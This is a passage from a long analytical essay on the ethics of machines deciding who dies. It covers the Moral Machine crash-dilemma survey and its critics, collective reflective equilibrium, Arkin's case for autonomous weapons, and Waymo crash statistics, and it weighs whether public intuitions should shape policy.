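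Harris also accuses the researchers of ignoring the law. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, although they had done it to survive. In 2000 doctors needed a long and careful legal process before they could separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker one would die. Harris thinks it is naive to use a survey to settle in advance whom a car may kill.

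Paulo and colleagues reply that laws can change, and that democracies may consider what people want when changing them, as long as they respect constitutional rights. The sailors decided in an emergency, while a rule for cars is a general policy that a legislature can debate beforehand. Majorities can be wrong, but so can philosophers, and studies have found that the order and wording of cases affect philosophers' moral judgements too. Paulo and colleagues concede that society needs some way to dismiss a majority that wants to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons. This is a good defence of consulting the public, but it doesn't show that the public's answers should determine the rule.

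The Moral Machine team mostly wants public preferences to inform policy rather than determine it. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) says that policy experts should make the rules, not referendums. Experts who know what the public wants can use that knowledge to break a tie among themselves, or to prepare an explanation if they choose something else. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an article by members of the team in Behavioral Scientist, says outright that engineers should not code the preferences collected on the website into cars.

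But LaCroix (2022) notes in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that three of the Moral Machine's authors also co-wrote the paper on the voting-based system, which uses those preferences to automate decisions. Harris's objection does apply to that system, although it is a prototype. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the advisory version, but that version weakens the argument from consent, because experts who only have to know what people want are free to ignore it.

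### Certain deaths and general rules

The Moral Machine's scenarios assume that the car can identify with certainty who is a doctor and who is homeless, and can predict exactly who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic and say they needed the assumption to keep the project manageable. They argue that simple cases isolate the principles people use, whereas a realistic crash would have so many details that the answers would apply to few other cases.

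Awad and colleagues also argue that the same trade-offs arise in ordinary driving. They imagine that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Two driverless programs would each reduce the total to 20 deaths. Program A would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and Program B would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Program B would make cycling hardly any safer, which many people would find unfair even though the total is the same. Designers face this kind of choice. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers about scenarios where death is certain don't solve it, but offer them as a starting point.

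Paulo and colleagues mention another defence, which philosophers use for far-fetched thought experiments in general. It relies on the contrast between two cases that are strange in the same way, rather than on anyone's reaction to a single case. If people spare a group more often when its members are young, they care about age, even if the crash is unrealistic. This defence supports the direction of a preference better than its size. A real car would need the size to compare, say, a 5% risk to a child with a 20% risk to an adult.

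Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, objects that the game presents a single crash, whereas an algorithm is a policy that applies to all of them. Sparing a baby instead of an old man may seem right once. As a rule for every car, Jaques argues, it would make a supermarket car park safe for children and deadly for the elderly, who would have to stop going out. Penalising jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. The car park example is exaggerated, since cars would apply the rule only when they couldn't avoid a crash, which should be rare. But the underlying point is right, because the same people would bear the extra risk every time, and players judging 13 separate crashes have no reason to think about that.

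### The missing option

The German commission rejected distinctions by age, while the Moral Machine's visitors seemed to want them. Some of this disagreement may come from the design of the game. Bigman and Gray, whose experiments on human and machine decision-makers came up earlier, suspected that many people would rather treat everyone equally and had no way to say so. They asked people how driverless cars should be programmed, with and without that option. Paulo and colleagues report the results:

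| Answer | Two options only | Equality option added | Equality option reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save children over the elderly | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Treat children and the elderly equally | not offered | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Save more lives over fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| Treat both groups equally | not offered | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In the first study, the option not to distinguish between people was the only one that didn't mention killing, so participants may have thought that nobody would die if they chose it. Bigman and Gray reworded it for a second study, and a majority still preferred not to distinguish by age. The preference for saving more lives held up much better than preferences based on age.

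The Moral Machine team replied with unpublished data. After a round, visitors could adjust sliders showing their own preferences, and could move the age slider to the middle if they wanted young and old treated equally. More than 99% of the 585,531 people who had this chance moved at least one slider, but the strong preferences, including the one for the young, remained strong. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people who had just spent a round saving children didn't want to contradict themselves. They add that "equally" is ambiguous. It could mean that the car ignores personal features or that it chooses at random, and a car that chose at random would kill the larger group about half the time, which hardly anyone wants.

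For age, the study with the explicit option seems the better evidence, because the sliders came after visitors had committed themselves. If so, the public is closer to the German commission than the Moral Machine suggests, and a car programmed from the forced choices would distinguish between people by age even though most people, if asked, would have told it not to.

### Answers that change from day to day

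Learning preferences from one survey also assumes that people would give the same answers next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with kidney transplants instead of crashes. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney, and some pairs were repeated in every session. When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, individuals almost never changed their answers. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. The paper also cites a 2023 study of trolley-style dilemmas, which are more like crashes, where 8–20% of people changed their answers.

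People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. Their answers were less stable when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards. Boerstler and colleagues also built a separate model of each person from each session's answers. In their second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Models of an imaginary person who always followed a fixed rule agreed on 89%, so some of the disagreement comes from the modelling itself.

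These studies were small, with 19 and 52 people in the analysis, but *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with 404. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and AI models were worse at predicting the answers of those who changed most. Some participants seemed to waver at random. Others relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, which could be a sign of either reflection or boredom. A designer would want to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from boredom, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

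Noothigattu and colleagues expected some inconsistency and argue that much of it cancels out when the system combines many voters. This is plausible for random inconsistency, and the kidney studies don't contradict it, because they measured individuals rather than totals. Combining voters wouldn't help if many people drifted in the same direction, for instance towards simpler rules. Awad and colleagues expect that opinions may well shift once driverless cars have killed real people. Averaging can't correct for that either, so researchers would have to survey people again.

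### Language models that have learned the answers

Preferences can also get into a machine without anyone deciding to put them there. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of human writing, and researchers have given them the Moral Machine's dilemmas to see what they picked up. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of such models on up to 10,000 crashes each. Takemoto calculated the nine AMCEs for every model and measured how far they were from the human ones:

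*D* = √(sum of the nine squared differences between the model's AMCEs and the human AMCEs)

Larger models were closer to people. *D* was proportional to *S*^−0.10, where *S* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model ten times larger was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for only about half the variation. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models.

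A model can match the direction of people's preferences but exaggerate their strength. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that large models tend to turn people's graded preferences into almost fixed rules. Where people spare the young three times out of four, such a model might do so nearly every time, and the minority view would almost disappear. The survey also reports that models' answers change with the language of the question and the character they are playing. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that models agreed with people's votes on other kinds of moral dilemma 62% to 88% of the time.

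Some models have also refused to choose, which the website didn't allow. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) initially found that models often refused. Models that do choose may reject the public's reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes a crash in which a car must kill either the four men inside it or four women crossing on a red light. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose to kill the men, on the grounds that a car should not actively target people even if they are breaking traffic laws. The Moral Machine's visitors, by contrast, counted jaywalking heavily against a pedestrian.

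It isn't obvious that developers should want their models to match the public more closely. LaCroix argues that a test of this kind measures how well a machine agrees with people's opinions, not how ethical it is. Takemoto's nine attributes include social status, for which the human figure is 0.35. A model that matched people on the other eight but gave a homeless person the same chance as an executive would have a *D* of 0.35. By this measure, it would be less aligned with human preferences than a model that also favoured the executive as much as the website's visitors did.

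## The view that intuitions count only after reflection

Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to save executives over homeless people and more lives over fewer. Few people would want a designer to build in the preference for executives, but many would want cars to save more lives. A designer who keeps one preference and drops the other needs some way of testing them. Philosophers who think intuitions count only after reflection usually turn to reflective equilibrium.

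### From one person's judgements to a whole public's

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for settling conflicts between people's interests. The method that grew out of this question starts with someone's considered judgements about particular cases. The person looks for principles that explain these judgements, finds cases where the two conflict, and changes whichever seems less secure. Sometimes the person gives up the principle, but people also sometimes "bite the bullet", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and give up a judgement to keep an attractive principle.

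Suppose Maria is confident that a sentry gun shouldn't choose to shoot a trespasser. She explains this with the principle that no machine should cause a death that no human decided on. Then she thinks of automatic emergency brakes, which prevent many crashes but may occasionally cause a fatal one. She doesn't want to ban the brakes, so she narrows her principle to forbid only machines that select a person to be killed. Next she learns that the gun would shoot fewer innocent people than a tired guard would. She can keep the principle and accept the extra deaths, or revise it again.

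If Maria only makes her own opinions consistent with one another, she reaches what philosophers call a narrow equilibrium. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, compares the result to a grammar, which describes how a person speaks. A consistent racist could also reach a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide reflective equilibrium, Maria also has to consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

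A government can't base its policy on Maria's judgements alone. But if the judgements come from millions of people, someone has to decide what the public contributes and who adjusts the judgements and principles to fit each other. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium: individual or public?*, would take judgements about cases from the public and leave the principles and the adjusting to philosophers, because philosophers' verdicts on cases are often contaminated by theories they already hold. A committed utilitarian who considers the sentry gun will probably just apply utilitarianism, so the answer can't be used to test utilitarianism.

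Baderin treats the method as a way of looking for moral truth, not as a democratic tool. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) want it to be both, so that the resulting policy is ethically defensible and politically legitimate. They argue that nobody should program a car to favour the majority's ethnic group, however popular that would be. But they don't think philosophers can replace the public, because moral theories rest partly on philosophers' own intuitions.

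### Collecting and screening the answers

The procedure begins by collecting people's views through large surveys and, where possible, citizens' juries, in which a small group discusses a question in depth. But what people say may differ from what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, whereas over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. They suggest using smaller studies of behaviour to correct the large surveys.

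The next step is screening, or "laundering". Researchers discard answers that depend on a passing mood, the order of the questions or irrelevant changes in wording. They check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and were representative of the population. They also remove obvious prejudice. Screening is a substitute for Rawls's conditions, which few survey respondents would meet.

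Savulescu and colleagues think the Moral Machine's data mostly pass. The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young men. But among the roughly 490,000 who gave details about themselves, no factor such as age, sex or income reversed any of the nine preferences. The results were also the same whether the dilemmas were shown in pictures or described in writing.

This verdict seems too generous. The thousands of older women on the website chose to play a game about car crashes, so they may not represent older women in general. When Bigman and Gray let people say that a car should treat children and the elderly equally, most people said so. If adding that option reverses the majority, the original answers about age were not robust in the way that screening is supposed to ensure.

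### Checking preferences against ethical theories

A group of deliberators, who may include ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public, then checks whether each remaining preference fits the main ethical theories. A preference that fits several theories has a stronger claim to shape policy, because more people can accept the reasons for it and because it is less likely to depend on one theory's mistakes.

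Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with three theories. Utilitarians want the most well-being overall. Contractualists, in the simplified version used here, ask what people would choose if they didn't know which person in the crash they would be. Kantians hold that human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. The illustration covers three of the Moral Machine's nine preferences and adds a preference about disability from an earlier study:

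| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save more lives | Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| Save the young | Yes | If the age gap is large | No | Perhaps, for large gaps |
| Save women | No | No | No | Reject |
| Save people without disabilities | Depends on the facts | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe | No | Undecided |

The contractualist case for saving more lives rests on each person's chance of survival. If one person is in one lifeboat and five are in another, and you might be any of the six, a rule of saving the larger group gives you a 5/6 chance of survival. Tossing a coin, which strict equality seems to require, gives you a 1/2 chance. In a survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 people chose to save the five.

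Age is a harder case. A contractualist would probably save a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, who has much less life left. But people in the same survey often preferred to toss a coin when the difference in life expectancy was small, such as 40 years against 41, so Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a policy might count only large differences. The public's preference about disability may rest on a factual mistake, since many disabled people report being very satisfied with their lives.

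Savulescu and colleagues reject the preference for saving women because none of the theories supports it, and they would reject it even if everyone held it. They say the same about preferences based on ethnicity or religion. Where reasonable theories disagree, they want public opinion to have much more influence. But they admit that they have no "ready recipe" for handling a popular intuition that some theories support and others reject.

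### An official body that overruled popular preferences

In 2017, the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had already issued 20 rules for self-driving cars. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives and a bishop. The rules require cars to protect people before animals or property, as the Moral Machine's visitors also wanted. But Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, which excludes the visitors' preferences for the young, for women and for the fit. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge gave the inviolability of human dignity as the reason for this rule.

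The commission says that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. This argument is closer to contractualism, although Savulescu and colleagues use the commission as their example of a Kantian approach. The argument also explains why age is different, because a rule that favours the young raises the risk to people who are already old.

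The commission nevertheless refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several. It couldn't agree on what the car should do when all of them are already in danger and the only question is how many will die.

This is an imperfect example of reflection correcting public opinion, because the commission overruled preferences that it hadn't measured. It finished its work the year before the Moral Machine's results came out, and in describing its methods it mentions expert hearings and test drives but no survey. It drew on constitutional principles, including a 2006 court ruling that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others.

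### Applying the procedure to machine killing

Savulescu and colleagues examined preferences about whom a car should spare. Someone could apply the same steps to the intuition that machines should not kill at all, which they did not examine.

There is plenty of data on public intuitions, including the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, but deciding which answers to screen out is less straightforward. Americans, for example, were more willing to support autonomous weapons that were described as more effective and as protecting soldiers. This difference suggests that some people's opposition is conditional. Researchers should not remove it as a framing effect, because effectiveness and soldiers' safety matter morally. They would have good reason, however, to discount answers from people who misunderstood what the weapon could do.

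The theories then lead to different conclusions. A utilitarian objects to machine killing only if it makes things worse overall. A contractualist who might turn out to be a civilian, a soldier or the target would probably choose whichever decision-maker was less likely to kill the wrong person. They might also care whether a machine killed them, but perhaps not enough to accept a much higher risk of death.

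Kantian ethics gives the intuition its strongest support, and the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving offers one version of the argument. In its example, a driver on a hillside road comes upon children playing and must either hit them or go over the cliff. If a programmer has decided in advance what the car will do, the car may do the right thing, but somebody else has made the decision about the driver's life. The commission was uneasy about this loss of autonomy, but it still allowed driverless cars if they cause less harm than human drivers, and said that introducing them might even be a moral duty.

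So only one of the three theories supports a complete ban on machine killing, and the procedure has no set method for such cases. A narrower rule, requiring a human to approve each killing whenever there is time, could gain wider support. Kantians can support it because a person makes the decision, and utilitarians and contractualists can accept it if that person catches some of the machine's mistakes. The procedure would then favour human authorisation before a machine turns off a ventilator or carries out a planned air strike, but it wouldn't prohibit driverless cars. If human approval led to many more deaths, utilitarians and contractualists would oppose it, and the outcome would depend on how much weight the public's view received.

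### Do the experts decide the outcome?

A sceptic could say that the people who screen intuitions for bias will call an intuition biased when they don't share it. Savulescu and colleagues reply that policymakers in their procedure represent the public and don't use their own intuitions. The surveys and citizens' juries come first and limit what the experts can conclude.

This is a good reply where there is an independent test for the bias. Anyone can check for order effects, for example, by reversing the order of the questions and seeing whether the answers change. No such test exists for prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that people who think disability is a mere difference would screen out the preference for non-disabled people at the start, while others would let it through for discussion. The screeners therefore have to take a side on a disputed moral question before the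 discussion begins. With machine killing, they would have to decide whether dislike of a machine making the decision is a bias or a legitimate moral concern.

A related worry is that the procedure will endorse whatever theorists already believed. Savulescu and colleagues answer that it uses several competing theories, each of which has survived decades of criticism, and that deliberators can give more weight to theories that better reflect public opinion. The lifeboat case supports this answer, since public opinion and the other two theories together outweighed strict equality.

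But CREP also changes Rawls's method in a way that makes the worry more serious. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, a strong intuition can lead someone to revise a theory. In CREP the theories mostly stay fixed, and the deliberators count how many of them support the intuition. Philosophers developed these theories for a world in which people did the killing. If a machine's decision to kill is a new kind of wrong, the public might notice it before the theories account for it, and the deliberators could then discard the intuition because too few theories support it.

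Savulescu's *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025) describes a more flexible version, in which deliberators sometimes modify the theories, though he says it is "not exactly clear" how they should choose. He considers whether to save a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old if either would live another 20 years. The public prefers to save the 35-year-old, but utilitarianism gives no reason to. Savulescu then finds a reason in desert, because the younger person has had less life and so deserves more. This supports the intuition, but it also shows that the outcome depends heavily on which principles the deliberators think of and whether they keep looking when the first few fail.

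A referendum would avoid relying on the experts. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) compare CREP with referendums on whether health services should take account of patients' responsibility for their own illnesses. They conclude that CREP can provide more substantive legitimacy, because a referendum often gives a crude answer that hides people's reasons and allows a majority to tyrannise a minority. They did not test this conclusion experimentally, and one of them helped to invent CREP. Still, their point about reasons applies to weapons. A yes-or-no vote on a ban would not distinguish voters who expect the weapons to malfunction from those who would object even if the weapons worked perfectly, and only the first group might change its mind if the technology improved.

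### Does deliberation change people's minds?

The view assumes that reflection makes a difference, but there is very little evidence about whether it does here. In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (Verdiesen and Dignum, 2022), 12 experts, including military staff, researchers and policymakers, considered an armed drone that protects soldiers clearing roadside bombs. The drone detects people behind a rock aiming weapons at the soldiers. The experts ranked the drone's possible responses, discussed the values at stake and ranked the responses again.

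| Option | Rank before | Rank after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn the soldiers only | 1 | 1 |
| Ask permission to fire | 2 | 2 |
| Identify the people with 99% confidence, then ask permission | 3 | 3 |
| Fire without asking | 4 | 5 |
| Identify the people with 99% confidence, then fire without asking | 5 | 4 |
| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The only change was that the two options without human authorisation swapped places. Most of the experts said they hadn't meant to change their rankings. In the kidney-transplant studies, people often changed their answers between sessions without any discussion, so a swap this small in a group of 12, with no comparison group, could easily be noise. The discussion did show why people disagreed. A computer-vision expert thought 99% confidence was too uncertain, while military participants thought it made the system more reliable.

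*When AI goes to war* (2017) is the closest thing to a study of ordinary people. Perez Vallejos, Wortham and Miakinkov ran two juries with 30 young people aged 16 and 17, who watched invented news reports about the terrorist group ISIS using autonomous drones in Syria and the Ukrainian army using humanoid robots. Some jurors argued that robots could spare soldiers' lives, but most concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. They kept returning to the idea that robots would escape control and destroy humanity, which appeared in neither scenario. Perez Vallejos and colleagues attribute this to stories such as *Frankenstein* and worry that it distracts people from more immediate dangers. The jurors also discussed some of those dangers, including hacking and faulty software, after the facilitator raised them.

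These juries can't show that deliberation preserved or changed anyone's opinion, because the researchers reported no measure of what the jurors thought beforehand. The facilitator's list of risks and the scenario that gave the weapons to terrorists may also have made the jurors more hostile. Opinions about life and death can change in such settings. *We ran England's first citizens' jury on assisted dying*, published in Civil Service World, reports that some of the 34 jurors changed their minds. But no published study seems to have measured ordinary people's views on lethal machines before and after they deliberated. A useful study would have a representative group discuss balanced evidence and compare them with similar people who answered the same questions twice without discussion.

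## The view that intuitions should give way to outcomes

Savulescu and colleagues proposed a procedure that would keep a popular intuition if enough ethical theories supported it. People who put outcomes first would instead compare how many people die if designers follow the intuition with how many die if they don't, and would set the intuition aside if following it led to more deaths.

### Arkin's argument

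The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research the US Army partly funded, made the case for autonomous weapons in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. His argument begins with soldiers, who commit war crimes out of revenge, fear, frustration and poor training, despite about 150 years of humanitarian law. Arkin calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". In his view, a machine could improve on soldiers without a person's full moral sense, as long as it obeyed the law of war better than they do in narrow situations and still completed the mission.

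He gives several reasons to think this is possible. A robot can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, because it doesn't need to protect itself. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources before shooting. It needn't feel anger or panic. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore whatever doesn't fit their expectations. This may be why the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

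Arkin argues that if autonomous weapons would save civilians, there may be a "moral imperative" to use them. He points out that Human Rights Watch, which wants to ban them, had taken a similar position on precision-guided bombs in cities.

Some of these reasons also apply to remote control. A drone piloted from another continent doesn't need to protect itself either, and it can carry the same sensors. Autonomy mainly adds speed and freedom from human emotion and bias. These may matter a lot, since Arkin notes that drone operators have also killed civilians. But it is fairer to compare an autonomous weapon with a person who has the best available equipment than with a frightened soldier at a checkpoint.

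Arkin's standard is the law of war, so his argument isn't only about counting lives. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, observe that earlier defenders of these weapons relied on consequences, and offer a defence that doesn't depend on them. Someone can therefore accept autonomous weapons without believing that only outcomes matter.

### What it costs to wait

Suppose a human-run system wrongly kills 100 people a year, and a machine carrying out the same missions would kill 80. If a government keeps the human-run system for five years because the public is uneasy, the cost is:

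(100 − 80) × 5 = 100 deaths

That is as many people as the human-run system kills in a year. Nobody could name them, because nobody can tell which victims the machine would have spared. The machine might also kill some people whom a human would have spared, so its 80 victims may not all be among the 100 killed under the human-run system.

The figure of 80 is only a claim, however, and it may come from the manufacturer. Suppose the probability that it is right is *p*, and that if it is wrong the machine will kill 140 people a year. The expected number of deaths a year is then:

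80*p* + 140(1 − *p*) = 140 − 60*p*

This equals 100 when *p* is two thirds. Below that, the public's unease saves lives, whatever the reason for it.

| Chance that the claim is right | Expected deaths a year with the machine | Effect of waiting five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 80 | 100 more deaths |
| 80% | 92 | 40 more deaths |
| 67% | 100 | No difference |
| 50% | 110 | 50 fewer deaths |

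A government can also find out whether the claim is true. Suppose the chance that it is true is 80%. If the government tests the machine for a year and then uses it only if it passes, it can expect to save 0.8 × 20 × 4 = 64 lives over the five years, compared with 40 if it switches immediately and never checks. It can expect to save 72 if it switches immediately, checks during the first year and withdraws the machine if it fails. But if the chance is only 50%, it can expect to save 40 lives by testing first and 30 by switching immediately and checking during the first year.

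This assumes that a year is long enough to find out. If the deaths were independent of one another, chance alone would typically move a yearly total of 80 up or down by about 9. A year should be enough to tell 80 deaths from 140, but might not be enough to tell 80 from 100.

The example also assumes the number of missions stays the same. If commanders used the machine 25% more often because it put none of their own soldiers at risk, it would kill 100 people a year and the advantage would be gone. Arkin mentions the worry that such weapons would make wars easier to start, and believes it has good answers.

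### The evidence on driverless cars

For cars, researchers can do this kind of calculation with real numbers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. They did the study, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group.

Crashes were hard to count the same way for automated vehicles and human drivers. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. So the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and kept the 22% that a reasonable person might have reported. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

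| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All crashes a person would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The overall difference is too large to be chance, although it varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was slightly higher than the human rate.

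Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but this is weak evidence about how deadly its cars are. They drove about 50 million miles, and human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, there would still be roughly a one in three chance of seeing none.

In September 2026 Waymo reported results for a much longer distance, more than 270 million miles. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. By this count, keeping the cars off the road until everyone felt comfortable with them would have meant at least 841 more people hurt. The human figure is an estimate that allows for unreported injuries and for the neighbourhoods where the cars drive, and Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

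There are other reasons for caution. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The results apply only to Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't publish how far their cars drive without a human, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

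Someone who cares only about outcomes still has to consider the public's reaction, because it affects those outcomes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes. If a company launches too early, the backlash could therefore lead to more deaths than the early launch prevents.

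### The missing evidence on weapons

Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for autonomous weapons. Arkin had tested a prototype in simulation, and he described his research as "baby-steps" towards a system that armies could use.

The IIHS researchers needed crash reports, mileage and a human baseline from the same cities. A similar study of weapons would need the number of attacks, a reliable count of the civilians killed and the record of human soldiers on similar missions. Armies keep much of this secret, and the two sides often disagree about who was a civilian. A weapon's good record in one place would also be a poor predictor of its performance in another. Waymo's advantage was about twice as large in Phoenix as in San Francisco, and nobody can assume that people in a war zone will behave like ordinary pedestrians, because an enemy who learns how a weapon recognises civilians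 has good reason to pose as a civilian.

A figure like the 80 in the invented example would therefore be little more than a guess. Arkin himself supports a moratorium until the weapons can meet international standards. In a later article, he restricts them to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, and to high-intensity wars between states. He objects to an immediate ban because it would come before researchers had found out whether the machines could protect civilians better.

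On present evidence, putting outcomes first favours letting Waymo's cars drive but doesn't favour deploying autonomous weapons. It gives less guidance about life support, where people disagree about which outcomes are bad. If a machine keeps a patient alive for ten years in a coma, some families would count that as a life saved and others as a terrible mistake.

### The debunking argument

Counting deaths doesn't answer the objection that a killing by a machine is a worse wrong than a killing by a human, however accurate the machine is. In the invented example, the machine's 80 killings would be worse overall if each was more than 1.25 times as bad as a killing by a human. Waymo's serious crashes would each have to be about 20 times as bad, which few people would accept. So when a machine is much safer, its supporters can give the intuition quite a lot of weight and still conclude that the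 machine is better overall. When the machine is only slightly safer, they need a reason to give the intuition little or no weight, which a debunking argument is supposed to provide.

The best-known arguments of this kind concern a runaway trolley. Most people would steer it away from five workmen and towards one, but wouldn't push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. The psychologist Joshua Greene used brain scans to argue that emotion drives the refusal to push. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), the philosopher Peter Singer explained the emotion by evolution. Our ancestors could only kill at close range, by hitting or strangling, so people developed strong feelings about that kind of violence. Singer asked why it should matter morally that someone killed "in a way that was possible a million years ago". Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out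 the argument roughly like this:

1. The emotions behind the intuition respond to whether the harm is close and personal.
2. Whether the harm is close and personal is morally irrelevant.
3. The intuition therefore responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. The intuition therefore has no weight, unlike the intuition that it is better to save more people.

This version can't explain away the aversion to killer robots. A missile that a computer fires from 50 miles away is about as impersonal as killing can be, so by this account it should, if anything, bother people less than a bayonet does.

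Greene makes a more relevant argument in a later paper, "Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality" (2014), which compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are our intuitions, and the manual mode is deliberate reasoning. Our intuitions work well in situations like those that shaped them, whether through evolution, culture or personal experience. They are least reliable on unfamiliar problems, where Greene argues we should rely more on reasoning. Few people have any experience of machines that choose whom to kill, so by this argument their intuitions about such machines deserve little trust.

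If Greene is right, people's moral intuition is least trustworthy now, before they get used to the weapons, which is when Sparrow wants societies to act on their revulsion. But the intuition could be unreliable and still be correct. The argument also applies to anyone who finds it obvious that a machine may kill as long as it kills fewer people, since that person has no more experience of the problem. And deliberate reasoning needs facts, which are mostly missing for weapons.

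### Is science fiction the cause?

A debunker could also attribute the public's objection to machine killing to films. Arkin warns against giving in to fears that Hollywood and science fiction "foist upon us", and the teenage jurors who discussed military robots seemed to have such fears. If films are the cause, the objection is poor evidence that machine killing is wrong.

In a study published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether films shape people's views on autonomous weapons. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on the weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had just been thinking about films. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons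 "killer robots" changed people's answers.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Asking the film questions first strengthened that opposition, but only among the most devoted fans. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that most of the opposition comes from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves.

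The study makes it unlikely that campaigners created the opposition by choosing a frightening name. It can't rule out that decades of films have influenced everybody, because a brief reminder adds little to what people already know, and there is no comparison group of Americans who have never heard of the Terminator. People may also be unaware of where their intuitions come from, as Haidt's volunteers seemed to be. The result for fans is also hard to interpret, since they weren't randomly assigned to watch the films. Still, a debunking argument needs positive evidence that an intuition has a bad cause, and this study found none for the general public.

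### Replies to the debunker

Berker mainly objects to the second premise of Singer's argument. A brain scan may show which feature of a case an intuition responds to, but it can't show that the feature is morally irrelevant. Singer has to rely on a moral intuition of his own to claim that, as he and Greene both admit. Berker thinks the science then contributes nothing, because anyone already sure that the feature was irrelevant could have dismissed the intuition without it.

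This objection seems too strong as a general rule. Suppose researchers found that people condemned a weapon only when it had a human shape and glowing red eyes. Almost everyone, including the people who condemned it, would agree that the weapon's appearance is irrelevant, and those people would have learned something about their own judgement. But the objection is very effective when the factor is the one people are arguing about. If the public objects because no human being decided that this person should die, a debunker can't just call that irrelevant, because its relevance is what the two sides disagree about.

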